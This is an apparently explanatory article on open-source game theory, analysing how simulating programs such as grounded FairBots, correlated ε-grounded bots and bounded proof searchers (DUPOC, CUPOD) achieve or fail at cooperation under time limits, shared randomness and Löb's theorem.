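A's 60 extra levels raise the chance of mutual cooperation by less than one percentage point compared with two 30-level programs. A even scores slightly less than B, because it cooperates slightly more often. Only B's author can fix this, by giving B more levels. If B also had 90, both players would average 2.99.

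### Why one player ends up exploited

In most of the games that go wrong, one player exploits the other. The players' runs use separate random numbers, so one may reach a low number in time while the other doesn't. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld called such simulations "complete fiction" when the players have no shared source of randomness. One program may simulate a history in which everyone cooperates while the other simulates one in which somebody defects, and the players' real moves are then inconsistent with each other.

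Without a time limit, this doesn't hurt two grounded FairBots, because every possible run ends in cooperation. A time limit adds runs that end in defection.

If both real programs read the same list of random numbers, as in one of Cooper and colleagues' designs, two 30-level copies would time out together or not at all. Both would cooperate in 79% of games and both would defect in the other 21%, so neither would exploit the other. Yet their average payoff would fall from 2.74 to 2.57, because the two payoffs add up to only 2 when both defect, compared with 5 when one player exploits the other.

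### The default action again

A default of defection ruined cooperation between two limited simulators because the program with the smaller limit always timed out. The same default barely lowers the average payoff between grounded programs with enough time. Two 90-level copies average 2.99, which is 0.01 less than they would get if they were certain to cooperate.

They are also very nearly in equilibrium. A timeout can only make such a program defect more often, which never helps its opponent, so the earlier result still applies and no opponent can average more than 3 if ε is at most 1/3. The most a player can gain by changing programs is 0.01, by switching to AlwaysCooperate. With 30 levels, the same switch gains 0.26, so the pair is much less stable.

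A program that cooperates after a timeout still lets a stalling defector get 5 every time. Grounding doesn't prevent this, because it shortens only simulation chains that pass through a grounded program, and the stalling defector never calls one.

An author can still choose a default between the two, such as cooperating with probability q after a timeout. The program then punishes a stalled defection only if it neither grounds nor cooperates by default, which happens with probability (1 − ε)(1 − q). An opponent that usually cooperates quickly but occasionally stalls and defects gains 2 points with each defection and loses 3(1 − ε)(1 − q) on average. To make this unprofitable, (1 − ε)(1 − q) must be at least 2/3. With ε = 0.05, q can be as high as about 0.30.

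| Probability of cooperating after a timeout | Two copies, 90 levels | Two copies, 30 levels | Stalling defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| ¼ | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.74 | 1.20 |

A default of ¼ is safe and helps mainly when the budget is small. For two 30-level copies, it raises the chance of mutual cooperation from 62% to 70%.

### Choosing ε for a given budget

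An author who can't get more time can raise ε instead, so that chains end sooner. To time out in only 1% of runs, a program with N levels needs ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/N). The cost is that the program more often cooperates with opponents that defect:

| Budget in levels | ε for 1% timeouts | Payoff against AlwaysDefect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
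| 459 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Twelve levels is the shortest budget that allows 1% timeouts without raising ε above 1/3.

The best timeout probability depends on the opponents and need not be 1%. Let t = (1 − ε)ᴺ be the probability of a timeout. With a default of defection, the program averages 3 − t − t² against its own copy and 1 − ε against AlwaysDefect. If half the opponents are copies and half always defect, the author should make t + t² + ε as small as possible. With 90 levels, the best ε is about 0.05. With 30 levels it is about 0.11, and the program then times out in about 3% of runs. Reducing that to 1% would lower its average against the defectors by more than it raised its average against the copies.

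### When each level costs more than the last

So far every level has taken the same time. With a simulation overhead of 2, one step at depth n costs the real program 2ⁿ steps. If a program needs only one step to draw its number and start a simulation, ten levels cost

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 steps,

so a budget of 1,000 steps buys about 10 levels. A program with ε = 0.05 and 10 levels times out in 60% of runs, and two such programs both cooperate in only 16% of games. The 90 levels that worked so well before would take about 10²⁷ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 40 billion years.

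With 10 levels, a program needs an ε of about 0.37 to finish in 99% of runs. That is above the limit of 1/3, so an opponent can profit by defecting occasionally. The profit is tiny, as the best such opponent averages about 3.005 points. To keep ε at 1/3, the program's author can either accept timeouts in 1.7% of runs or allow 12 levels, which take 4,095 steps. A more serious drawback is that the program loses a third of a point, on average, against every unconditional defector.

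Assuming one step per level is also optimistic. If drawing a number and starting a simulation took 30 steps, the 1,000 steps would allow only 5 levels, and a program with ε = 1/3 would time out in 13% of runs.

Without a time limit, the overhead makes the average running time infinite when ε is 1/2 or less. The program at depth n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ and takes 2ⁿ steps, so it adds (2(1 − ε))ⁿ steps to the average. With ε = 0.05, successive depths add 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and so on, and the sum grows without bound. Every run still finishes with probability 1, but the rare deep runs take so many steps that the average is infinite. If ε is greater than 1/2, the average is finite because the probability of reaching each depth falls faster than the number of steps grows.

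A smaller overhead allows a smaller ε, but the benefit is limited. If the overhead is s, the average is finite only if ε is greater than 1 − 1/s, so even s = 1.1 requires an ε above about 0.09. If ε stays within the limit of 1/3, the average can be finite only if the overhead is below 1.5.

Cooper and colleagues found the same threshold of 1/2 for their programs, but for a different reason. Those programs simulate every player, including themselves, so the number of simulations at least doubles at each level. If two or more of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite even when simulation has no overhead. Most of those simulations are duplicates, so a program can fix the problem by storing their results. Two ordinary grounded FairBots have no duplicates to store, since each call in the chain draws a new number. Their only problem is the overhead of running one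 program inside another.

### Whether the back-and-forth is necessary

Filan compared the grounded FairBot with programs that prove things about each other. Two such programs need to find only one proof that they will cooperate, and the length of that proof doesn't depend on any ε, unlike the running time of grounded FairBots. Duclaux and colleagues also preferred proofs, but their reason was that naive simulators recurse infinitely when they simulate each other, a problem that grounding removes.

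Oesterheld's clever compiler would pick a random depth, take the action that the program at that depth plays without simulating its opponent, and then apply the two programs' responses in turn, starting from that action. He had in mind the kind of pattern-matching that compilers already do, not a general proof search.

Under a time limit this could make a great difference, because a depth of 60 would take hardly more work than a depth of 2. It is also enough for one of the two programs to have the shortcut. Suppose A can recognise that B is a grounded FairBot and that the two will cooperate, but B simulates in the ordinary way:

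```
B(A)                  draws 0.40, so it runs A
    A(B)              recognises B and returns Cooperate at once
```

B gets its answer at depth 1, so it should not time out. A more capable program on one side can therefore make up for a short time limit on the other, which A's 90 levels could not do.

The difficulty is recognising B. Filan considered a cruder version that looks first for its own text, then for the text of the plain grounded FairBot, and simulates its opponent only if it finds neither. An extra space in the opponent's text defeats this check, just as it defeats the exact-copy program's check, but this program then simulates the opponent and still cooperates unless time runs out.

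### Looking for "nice" programs instead

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* addresses the same problem of long running times by trying to avoid nested simulation altogether. The post calls a program nice if it won't try to exploit an opponent it predicts will cooperate. A program could cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others. Such a program would itself be nice, so two of them should identify each other as nice and cooperate. But the author couldn't find a reliable test for niceness.

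The first attempt runs the opponent against AlwaysCooperate and cooperates if the opponent does. This test is fast, and a grounded FairBot passes it at once because it can only defect by copying a defection. But an opponent can detect whether it is facing AlwaysCooperate. The post's counterexample runs its own opponent with nothing as input. AlwaysCooperate ignores its input and cooperates, so the counterexample cooperates too and passes the test. The testing program crashes because it needs a real program to run, and the counterexample defects against it. The author argues that no repair to this test will help, because an opponent can always check which program it is facing and treat a test opponent differently.

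The second attempt instead edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the testing program with "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited code can still return "defect". After this edit, both branches of the grounded FairBot return "cooperate", so it passes. The edit also removes the circularity, because the opponent's code no longer runs the testing program.

An edit that replaced every simulation of the testing program could be exploited. Tester, which runs its opponent against AlwaysDefect and copies the result, would pass the test. In the real game, however, the testing program defects against AlwaysDefect, so Tester would defect while the testing program cooperated. The author therefore replaces only simulations of the testing program playing against the opponent itself. The rules would also have to forbid programs from copying or renaming their opponent, since either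 could hide a simulation from the edit.

Even if all this worked, two of these inspecting programs would defect against each other. Neither runs the other, so the edit has nothing to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the remaining code will do. The author considered replacing inspections as well as simulations, but then an opponent could rewrite the inspecting program to "return defect", inspect that version and still pass.

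The time limit causes the other problem. The post describes BudgetBot, a limited simulator that defects if its simulation takes more than one second. It passes the test because the edit removes the only slow part of its code. In the real game, inspecting BudgetBot's code may take more than a second. If it does, BudgetBot times out and defects, while the inspecting program cooperates and gets 0.

The author adds that BudgetBot will time out just as readily against a grounded FairBot. In the budget model, BudgetBot never cooperates outright, so only every other program in the chain can end it. If its one-second limit is enough for 30 levels, only 15 of the programs can draw a low number, and with ε = 0.05 BudgetBot times out in 46% of games. The grounded FairBot, which has no time limit of its own, copies such a timeout in 44% of games. Both cooperate in only 30% of games, compared with 62%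 for two grounded programs with 30 levels each, so leaving the grounding to the other program loses about half of the cooperation when time is short.

A reader of the post suggested giving each program a limited number of computing steps, called "gas", and having it pass part of its remaining gas to each simulation it runs. The whole chain would then use no more steps than the real program was given. But if a program can read how much gas it has, it can distinguish a simulation from the real game, as ClockReader did with its clock, and cooperate only when it has less than the full amount.

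## Three or more players

Much of the work on program games, including the framework of Duclaux and colleagues, covers only two players. A grounded FairBot with one opponent starts at most one simulation, so the nested simulations form a single chain. With two opponents, the obvious extension is to cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents, cooperating only if both cooperate. Each of those simulations may start two more, so the simulations form a tree.

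Each program in the tree starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the expected number at depth 10 is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Cooper and colleagues showed that such a run may never end, although every program in it has some chance of stopping. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if the first program cooperates outright or if both of its simulations finish, so

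h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller one is correct. Working down the tree with ε = 0.1 shows why. The run ends at depth 0 with probability 0.1, by depth 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109, and by depth 2 with probability 0.1107. These probabilities approach 1/9 but never pass it, so the run continues forever with probability 8/9. The three players' moves come from three separate runs, and all three finish in one game in 729.

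With three players, an ε of 1/2 or more makes every run finish with probability 1, but then at least half the time each program cooperates without simulating the others. Larger groups need a higher ε, at least 0.9 if eleven players all simulate each other.

### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can avoid the branching by picking one opponent at random and copying that opponent's action. Cooper and colleagues showed that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each cooperator gives 1 point to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2 points. Each player gets 3 points if all three cooperate and 2 if all three defect.

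Suppose Player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the resulting probability that each of the others defects. When Player 2's program simulates someone, half the time it is Player 1 and half the time it is Player 3, so

p = ½(1 − ε)q + ½(1 − ε)p, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains 1 point by defecting and loses 1 point for each other player who defects, so its average gain is q − 2p. This is zero or less if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to find out who defected first, because a defection hurts everyone else equally.

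Other games require a punishment aimed at one player. In an example from the same paper, Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on the payoffs, or punish Player 2 or Player 3 by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. The table shows what can happen if Player 2 defects:

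| Actions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only Player 2 defects | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 3 also defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 3 also defects, Player 1 punishes Player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 also defects, Player 1 punishes Player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Switching to AlwaysDefect leaves Player 2 with less than 6 only if Player 3 retaliates and Player 1 punishes Player 2 rather than Player 3. Suppose Players 2 and 3 submit programs that simulate each other, and Player 1's program simulates one of them at random. If Player 2 switches to AlwaysDefect, Player 3's program nearly always copies the defection, so Player 1's program finds a defection whichever one it simulates. If it punishes the player it simulated, it punishes each of them about half the time, so the transfers cancel and Player 2 averages about 8.

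Player 1's program could simulate Player 2 more often than Player 3. To deter Player 2, the probability of simulating Player 2 would have to exceed the probability of simulating Player 3 by more than 2/3. Deterring Player 3 would require the reverse, so no choice of probabilities deters both. Player 1's program needs a record of both players' moves that shows who defected first.

### A simulated history for everyone

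Cooper and colleagues' programs build this record using the shared list of random numbers described earlier as a countdown. They call the design a correlated ε-grounded π-bot, where π is the policy that turns a history of moves into an action:

```
CorrelatedBot(other programs, shared list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        for each player, including this one:
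            run that player's program on the shared list
                with the first T + 1 − t numbers removed
            record the result as that player's move in round t
    return Policy(all recorded moves)
```

The first line sets the length of the history. If T is 0, the loop doesn't run, and the program plays whatever its policy prescribes for an empty history. Otherwise the program fills in the rounds in order. With ε = 0.05 and the list 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, …, T is 3:

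- For round 1, the program removes three numbers. Every simulated program receives a list that starts with 0.04, so its count is 0 and it acts at once.
- For round 2, it removes two numbers. The simulated programs have a count of 1, so they look back at round 1 before acting.
- For round 3, it removes one number, and the simulated programs look back at two rounds.

The real programs then act in round 4. All the simulations stop at the same number, 0.04, so the tree has at most three levels below the real program, however many players there are.

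The history can contain every player's moves in every round, so the policy can be one that the two-player π-bot couldn't use, such as grim trigger. In the punishment game, Player 1's policy can be to cooperate until someone defects and then punish whoever defected first.

Each program also has a private list of random numbers, and the others can't predict what it does with them. The simulations therefore replace a program's action with a special symbol if the program reads its private list, and a policy can punish that symbol like a defection. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said this might be necessary because, if someone can steal any of 20 resources and picks one at random, the others may be able to stop the theft only by predicting which one. He also gave an example where the rule is awkward, in which a player must use the shared numbers to choose a password, so everyone else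 can work it out.

### Halting and running time

The countdown already ensures that these programs finish against each other with probability 1, even with different values of ε. For the design to be an equilibrium, they also have to finish when one player switches to something else. Cooper and colleagues proved that they do, whatever the outsider program is, under a few conditions:

- The outsider doesn't simulate itself playing against the same opponents.
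- It runs a finite number of simulations of the other players, and finishes if they do.
- Each time it passes on the shared list, it removes at most some fixed number of entries, c, from the front. It may remove none.

A technical condition also stops the outsider from choosing lists that would arise with probability zero. The proof uses the fact that, with probability 1, the list eventually contains c + 1 numbers in a row that are all below the smallest ε the other programs use. Once the simulations reach that run, the outsider can't skip past all of it, so any program it simulates there stops immediately. The theorem doesn't cover an outsider that makes up its own list and restarts everyone's countdown.

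Running time is a separate problem. With three players, a program with a count of 3 would start 63 simulations if it ran each one from scratch. Each extra round adds three more programs, each with a tree as large as the previous one, so the total number of runs, including the program itself, quadruples each round and is 4ᵀ for a count of T. With a count of 19, the average when ε = 0.05, that is about 275 billion. Long counts don't become rare quickly enough to offset this growth, so the average running time is infinite, as mentioned earlier. With three programs that all use the same ε, this happens for any ε up to 3/4, not just below 1/2.

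Storing the results, a technique called memoization, removes the repeats. Each round has only three different simulations, one for each player, so a count of 19 then takes 57 runs. Cooper and colleagues proved that the average running time becomes finite and polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value among the programs, as long as the policies run in polynomial time. If a policy takes the same time regardless of the history's length, the average grows in proportion to 1/ε. If its time grows in proportion to the history's length, the average grows at most in proportion to 1/ε².

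Memoization can also remove the compounding overhead that used up so much of the time limit in deep simulations. The loop starts with round 1, so when a simulated program in round 2 requests the moves from round 1, the real program already has them. If the real program supplies these stored answers, it never runs a simulation inside a simulation, and it incurs the overhead once instead of at every level.

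### What the players can achieve with a shared list

Cooper and colleagues proved a full folk theorem for players with a shared list. Any average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions can be reached in some equilibrium of their programs, provided that each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others can hold them to and ε is small enough. The theorem is like Tennenholtz's, but it doesn't require matching texts.

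It also covers outcomes that players can't reach by acting independently. Suppose a player scored 7 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The players could take turns exploiting each other based on whether T is odd or even, and would average about 3.5 each instead of the 3 they get from always cooperating.

The proof relies on the comparison with a repeated game. The programs follow an agreed sequence of moves and punish the first player to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

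- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects, up to two defectors get 14 each, with the lower-numbered pirates first in line. Everyone else gets nothing.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others still get 10.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and someone defects, the lawyer has no effect.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

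A single pirate who defects therefore gains 4 pieces, unless both of the others hire lawyers at the same time, in which case the defector loses 1. With a shared list, each program can cooperate if the history contains only cooperation and hire a lawyer otherwise. Suppose Pirate 1's program first defects in a certain round. If the game gets that far, the round is the real one with probability ε, and the pirate gains 4. With probability 1 − ε, the round is part of the simulated history, both of the other programs find the defection there, and the pirate loses at least 1. Defecting has no expected gain if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, so ε can be as high as 1/5.

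Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems, because they also allow very bad outcomes. An equilibrium only has to give each player slightly more than they would get under the worst punishment the others could inflict. And when there are many equilibria, people who write their programs separately are less likely to choose the same one.

### Without a shared list

If the players have no shared list, each program can draw its own and pass shortened copies to the programs it simulates. Cooper and colleagues call such a program an uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot. The results on halting and running time still hold, but the pirates can no longer sustain full cooperation.

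Pirate 1 can exploit the separate lists with a program that finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below 3/4. The others' simulations remove only numbers before this one, so every simulated copy of Pirate 1's program reads the same number. The program therefore defects in every round of a simulated history or in none, and a longer history doesn't make the other programs more likely to detect a defection.

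Pirates 2 and 3 use different lists, so each of their programs finds a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what Pirate 1 really does. Suppose each hires a lawyer when it finds one. Both do so with probability at most 9/16, and Pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise Pirate 1 averages 13, from a 3/4 chance of 14 and a 1/4 chance of 10. The overall average is at least

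9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, Pirate 1 still averages at least 10.66.

A more sophisticated simulator couldn't solve this either. Cooper and colleagues considered all programs that use the others' code only by running it, under conditions that keep them from comparing code indirectly or running forever as a threat. Each run has a level, the depth of the simulations it makes. If a player deviates only at or above some level, another program can detect this only if its own level is higher than that.

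Let t be the highest level that Pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects at that level and above. Pirate 2's program must reach level t + 1 with probability at least 3/4 to make this unprofitable. But Pirate 2 could then defect at level t + 1 and above, and Pirate 1's program would have to reach level t + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter that. This contradicts the choice of t, so no program of this kind can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness.

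With separate lists, the folk theorem still holds if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. In the punishment game, for example, if Player 2's program defects with probability q, Player 2 gains 5q, but Player 1's punishment and Player 3's retaliation each reduce Player 2's payoff by at least 3q(1 − ε) on average. These losses add up even if they happen in different games, so Player 2 loses more than it gains on average when ε is below 1/6. The pirates' lawyers, by contrast, have an effect only if both are there at once, which separate lists can't ensure.

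Separate lists can also fail with only two players. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, who then has $6 and either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. Player 2 can then keep everything with a small probability q and earn (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. If Player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, Player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Running two simulations doesn't make the tree grow here, because Player 2's program can return $4 without simulating anyone.

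### Where the shared numbers could come from

Each author could put a random seed in their program, and the programs could combine the seeds to generate a common list. As long as the others choose their seeds uniformly at random, no single author can influence the result. But seeds of limited length can produce only a limited number of lists, so there is a highest possible count. A program at that count can't be inside a simulation, so it can safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, working out the highest count would take more effort than it was worth.

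Filan was concerned that, because the real world has many public sources of random numbers, the programmers would have to agree on which one to use and how to read it. If they choose different sources, the programs still finish but have no shared list.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoided the need for agreement between programs by giving the players a shared device. The device takes the code of two AI agents, simulates them playing the game against each other, and shows both of them the result before they act. A single simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have seen the result can infer that they are in the real game, where their actions can't affect the other's choice, so both defect.

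In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have the device, and so do the agents in their simulations. Each time an agent uses the device, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it fails to run, which ends the chain. An agent that has just watched some simulations may itself be in one, so if it defects, the agents above it may see that and respond. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so the usual folk theorems apply. They also noted that a player could use grim trigger for extortion, for example by demanding that the other player accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

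If the device has a limited simulation budget, the game is instead equivalent to one with a limited number of rounds, which creates the same difficulty as a highest possible count.

### A time limit with a shared list

A program can read its count before it simulates anyone, so its author can set the budget as the highest count it will handle. The following original calculation uses the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. A and B share a list, and both have ε = 0.05. Each cooperates if T is 0 and otherwise copies its opponent's move in the last simulated round. A handles counts up to 90 and B up to 50, and each defects above its limit.

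| Count | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 92.7% | cooperates | cooperates |
| 51 | 0.4% | cooperates | defects |
| 52 or more | 6.9% | defects | defects |

When T is 51, B is over its limit and defects. A simulates B with a count of 50, at which B cooperates, so A cooperates too. When T is 52, A simulates B with a count of 51, at which B defects, so A defects. The same happens at higher counts until A passes its own limit and defects anyway. B therefore exploits A at only one count, however far apart the limits are. If the programs drew their numbers separately, as ordinary grounded FairBots do, B would exploit A in 6.8% of games and A would exploit B in 6.4%.

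A gains nothing from its higher limit. If A also stopped at 50, both programs would defect at a count of 51, and A's average payoff would rise from 2.850 to 2.854.

A's author can raise A's score slightly more by making A defect whenever T is 50 or more. At 50, B has seen only cooperation and cooperates, so A gets 5 instead of 3. B can't punish this, because it defects at every higher count anyway. The change adds only about 0.01 points to A's average score, but B's author could respond by making B defect from 49 upwards, A's author could then make A defect from 48, and so on until both programs always defect.

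Higher limits reduce the incentive to take the first step of this process and make timeouts rarer. With stored results, a program with a limit of 200 needs at most 400 simulated runs, and two such programs would both cooperate in all but about one game in 30,000.

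## The same problem in bounded proof search

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do, instead of running it. It still needs a budget, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would otherwise go on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied two programs that look for proofs of up to k symbols. DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and CUPOD for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

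```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    search every text of up to k symbols for a proof that
        the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search finds one:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect

CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    search every text of up to k symbols for a proof that
        the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if the search finds one:
        return Defect
    else:
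        return Cooperate
```

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Any program's text can be encoded as a number, so the system can express facts about programs in any language. A program can check mechanically whether a text is a valid proof. DUPOC is a bounded version of Barasz and colleagues' FairBot, which can search for proofs without limit.

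CUPOD cooperates with AlwaysDefect when its budget is 10 symbols, because no proof that AlwaysDefect defects is that short. With a budget of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily, so CUPOD defects.

The results below assume that the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so no program can exploit it, by stalling or otherwise. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates, but a defector can exploit it if the proof of its defection takes more than k symbols.

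Slow cooperators are less of a problem here than for limited simulators, because a proof can describe a loop without going through every step. The proof that a program cooperates after wasting two billion steps is hardly longer than the proof for two thousand.

### Why the search seems certain to fail

Suppose DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Critch and colleagues described this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% of them predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

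The usual reason is the same regress that naive simulators face. A proof that the copy cooperates would seem to need a proof that the copy finds a proof that the original finds a proof, and so on, which can't fit into k symbols. The budget also doesn't shrink at each level to end the chain, since each program searches for proofs about an opponent with the full budget k.

Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate if k is large enough, contrary to the prediction. Unlike a simulation, which has to contain the simulated program's whole run, a proof that a search succeeds doesn't have to contain the search.

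### Löb's theorem

The result rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns a proof system that can express facts about its own proofs:

If the system proves "if p has a proof, then p is true", then the system proves p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in number theory. If the system could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if it has a proof, it could also prove the hypothesis itself. A sound system can therefore prove such a claim only about statements that it can prove anyway.

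Let p be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and the program cooperates, which makes p true. The system can prove this implication from the code without knowing whether such a proof exists. Löb's theorem then suggests that the system also proves p, although the original theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof.

### The argument, with lengths

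To keep track of lengths, choose a number g much smaller than k and consider this sentence, called Ψ:

Ψ: "If Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then the two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate."

A sentence can refer to itself in this way by much the same quoting trick that Howard's exact-copy program used. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols.
2. The system can check that proof line by line, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols.
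3. Combining this fact with Ψ gives a proof that the two copies cooperate. If g is small enough compared with k, the combined proof fits into k symbols.
4. Both copies find a proof of that length, so both cooperate.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, the copies cooperate. That is exactly Ψ, so these steps are themselves a proof of Ψ.
6. If this proof of Ψ takes at most g symbols, the condition in Ψ holds, and the copies cooperate.

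The last step works for large k because the proof of Ψ is the same for every k, apart from a few lines that contain the number k. Writing a trillion in binary takes only 40 digits, so the proof grows far more slowly than the budget.

Critch turned this argument into a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let Prov(n, p) mean that p has a proof of at most n symbols. Suppose the system proves, for every k,

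Prov(f(k), p(k)) → p(k).

Then, if f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The required growth rate depends on how many symbols step 2 takes. Let E(n) be the number of symbols the system needs to prove that a given statement has an n-symbol proof. The limit f(k) must outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. DUPOC's limit is k itself, which easily meets this condition if E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expected for practical proof systems.

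Duclaux and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. About 96,000 of their 159,000 lines deal with the proof length that step 2 requires. They proved that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because any power of log k eventually falls below k, but the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The real threshold for DUPOC may be much lower, but the proofs show only that one exists.

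### How long each budget must be

The two budgets don't have to be equal. Suppose Player 1's program has budget m and Player 2's has budget n. Critch proved that there is a threshold r such that both programs cooperate whenever

m > r and n > r.

The threshold r depends on the proof system and the design of the two programs, but not on m or n. One budget can therefore be a million times the other, as long as both exceed r.

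The theorem also requires each program to search beyond its own budget, by an allowance G(ℓ) that depends on the length ℓ of the opponent's code. Player 1's program searches up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, and Player 2's does the same with n and the length of Player 1's code. A proof about an opponent has to identify its code, which includes its budget. Without the allowance, a program might not have room to write down an opponent's very large budget.

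The allowance must satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) is a function that outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c but grows more slowly than k. If E(n) is proportional to n, one suitable choice is f(k) = (log₂ k)², and the condition becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². For an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code, the allowance must then exceed six million symbols.

Each program must cooperate whenever there is a proof within its search limit that its opponent cooperates, and the proof system must be able to verify this from the code. The programs don't have to be copies of each other or use the same programming language. Critch and colleagues' result for two copies of DUPOC(k) needs no allowance, but it assumes equal search limits.

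If one DUPOC's budget is too small for it to find a proof, that program defects. The other then defects too, since it can't prove the false claim that its opponent cooperates. Two DUPOCs therefore play the same action, whatever their budgets.

### Why the defaults work in reverse

The bounded theorem also applies to CUPOD. Let p be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". If CUPOD finds a proof of p, it defects, which makes p true. For large k the proof exists, so both copies find it and defect. If k is very small, they find no proof and cooperate.

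The table compares these programs with limited simulators, which always play a default that they share:

| Shared default | Limited simulators | Proof searchers, short budgets | Proof searchers, long budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | both defect | both defect | both cooperate (DUPOC) |
| Cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect (CUPOD) |

The default still determines the outcome, but indirectly, through what the program searches for. A DUPOC defects when it finds no proof, so its author makes it search for one that justifies cooperating. Finding that proof makes the program cooperate, which is what was proved. A CUPOD searches for a proof that justifies defecting, and finding one is self-fulfilling in the same way.

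Two DUPOCs with large enough budgets are also in equilibrium, unlike two limited simulators. Each player gets 3, and no other program can get more than that against DUPOC because DUPOC can't be exploited.

Critch and colleagues warned that if two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, opening their internal rules to inspection could make both defect. They recommended that institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before opening their rules.

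Whether a proof search will fulfil itself is easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They expected it to cooperate with AlwaysCooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that for large k it defects against every program. A proof of the conditional would make DIMCID defect, so "I cooperate" would be false. In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so this one would be true whatever the opponent does. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore finds the proof.

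### DUPOC against CUPOD

Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k). DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, while CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. There are four possibilities:

| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | cooperates | defects |
| succeeds | fails | cooperates | cooperates |
| fails | succeeds | defects | defects |
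| fails | fails | defects | cooperates |

The two searches can't both succeed, because both would then have proved false statements. Critch and colleagues conjectured that both fail for large k, but couldn't rule out that only one fails.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that both searches fail at every common budget k, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

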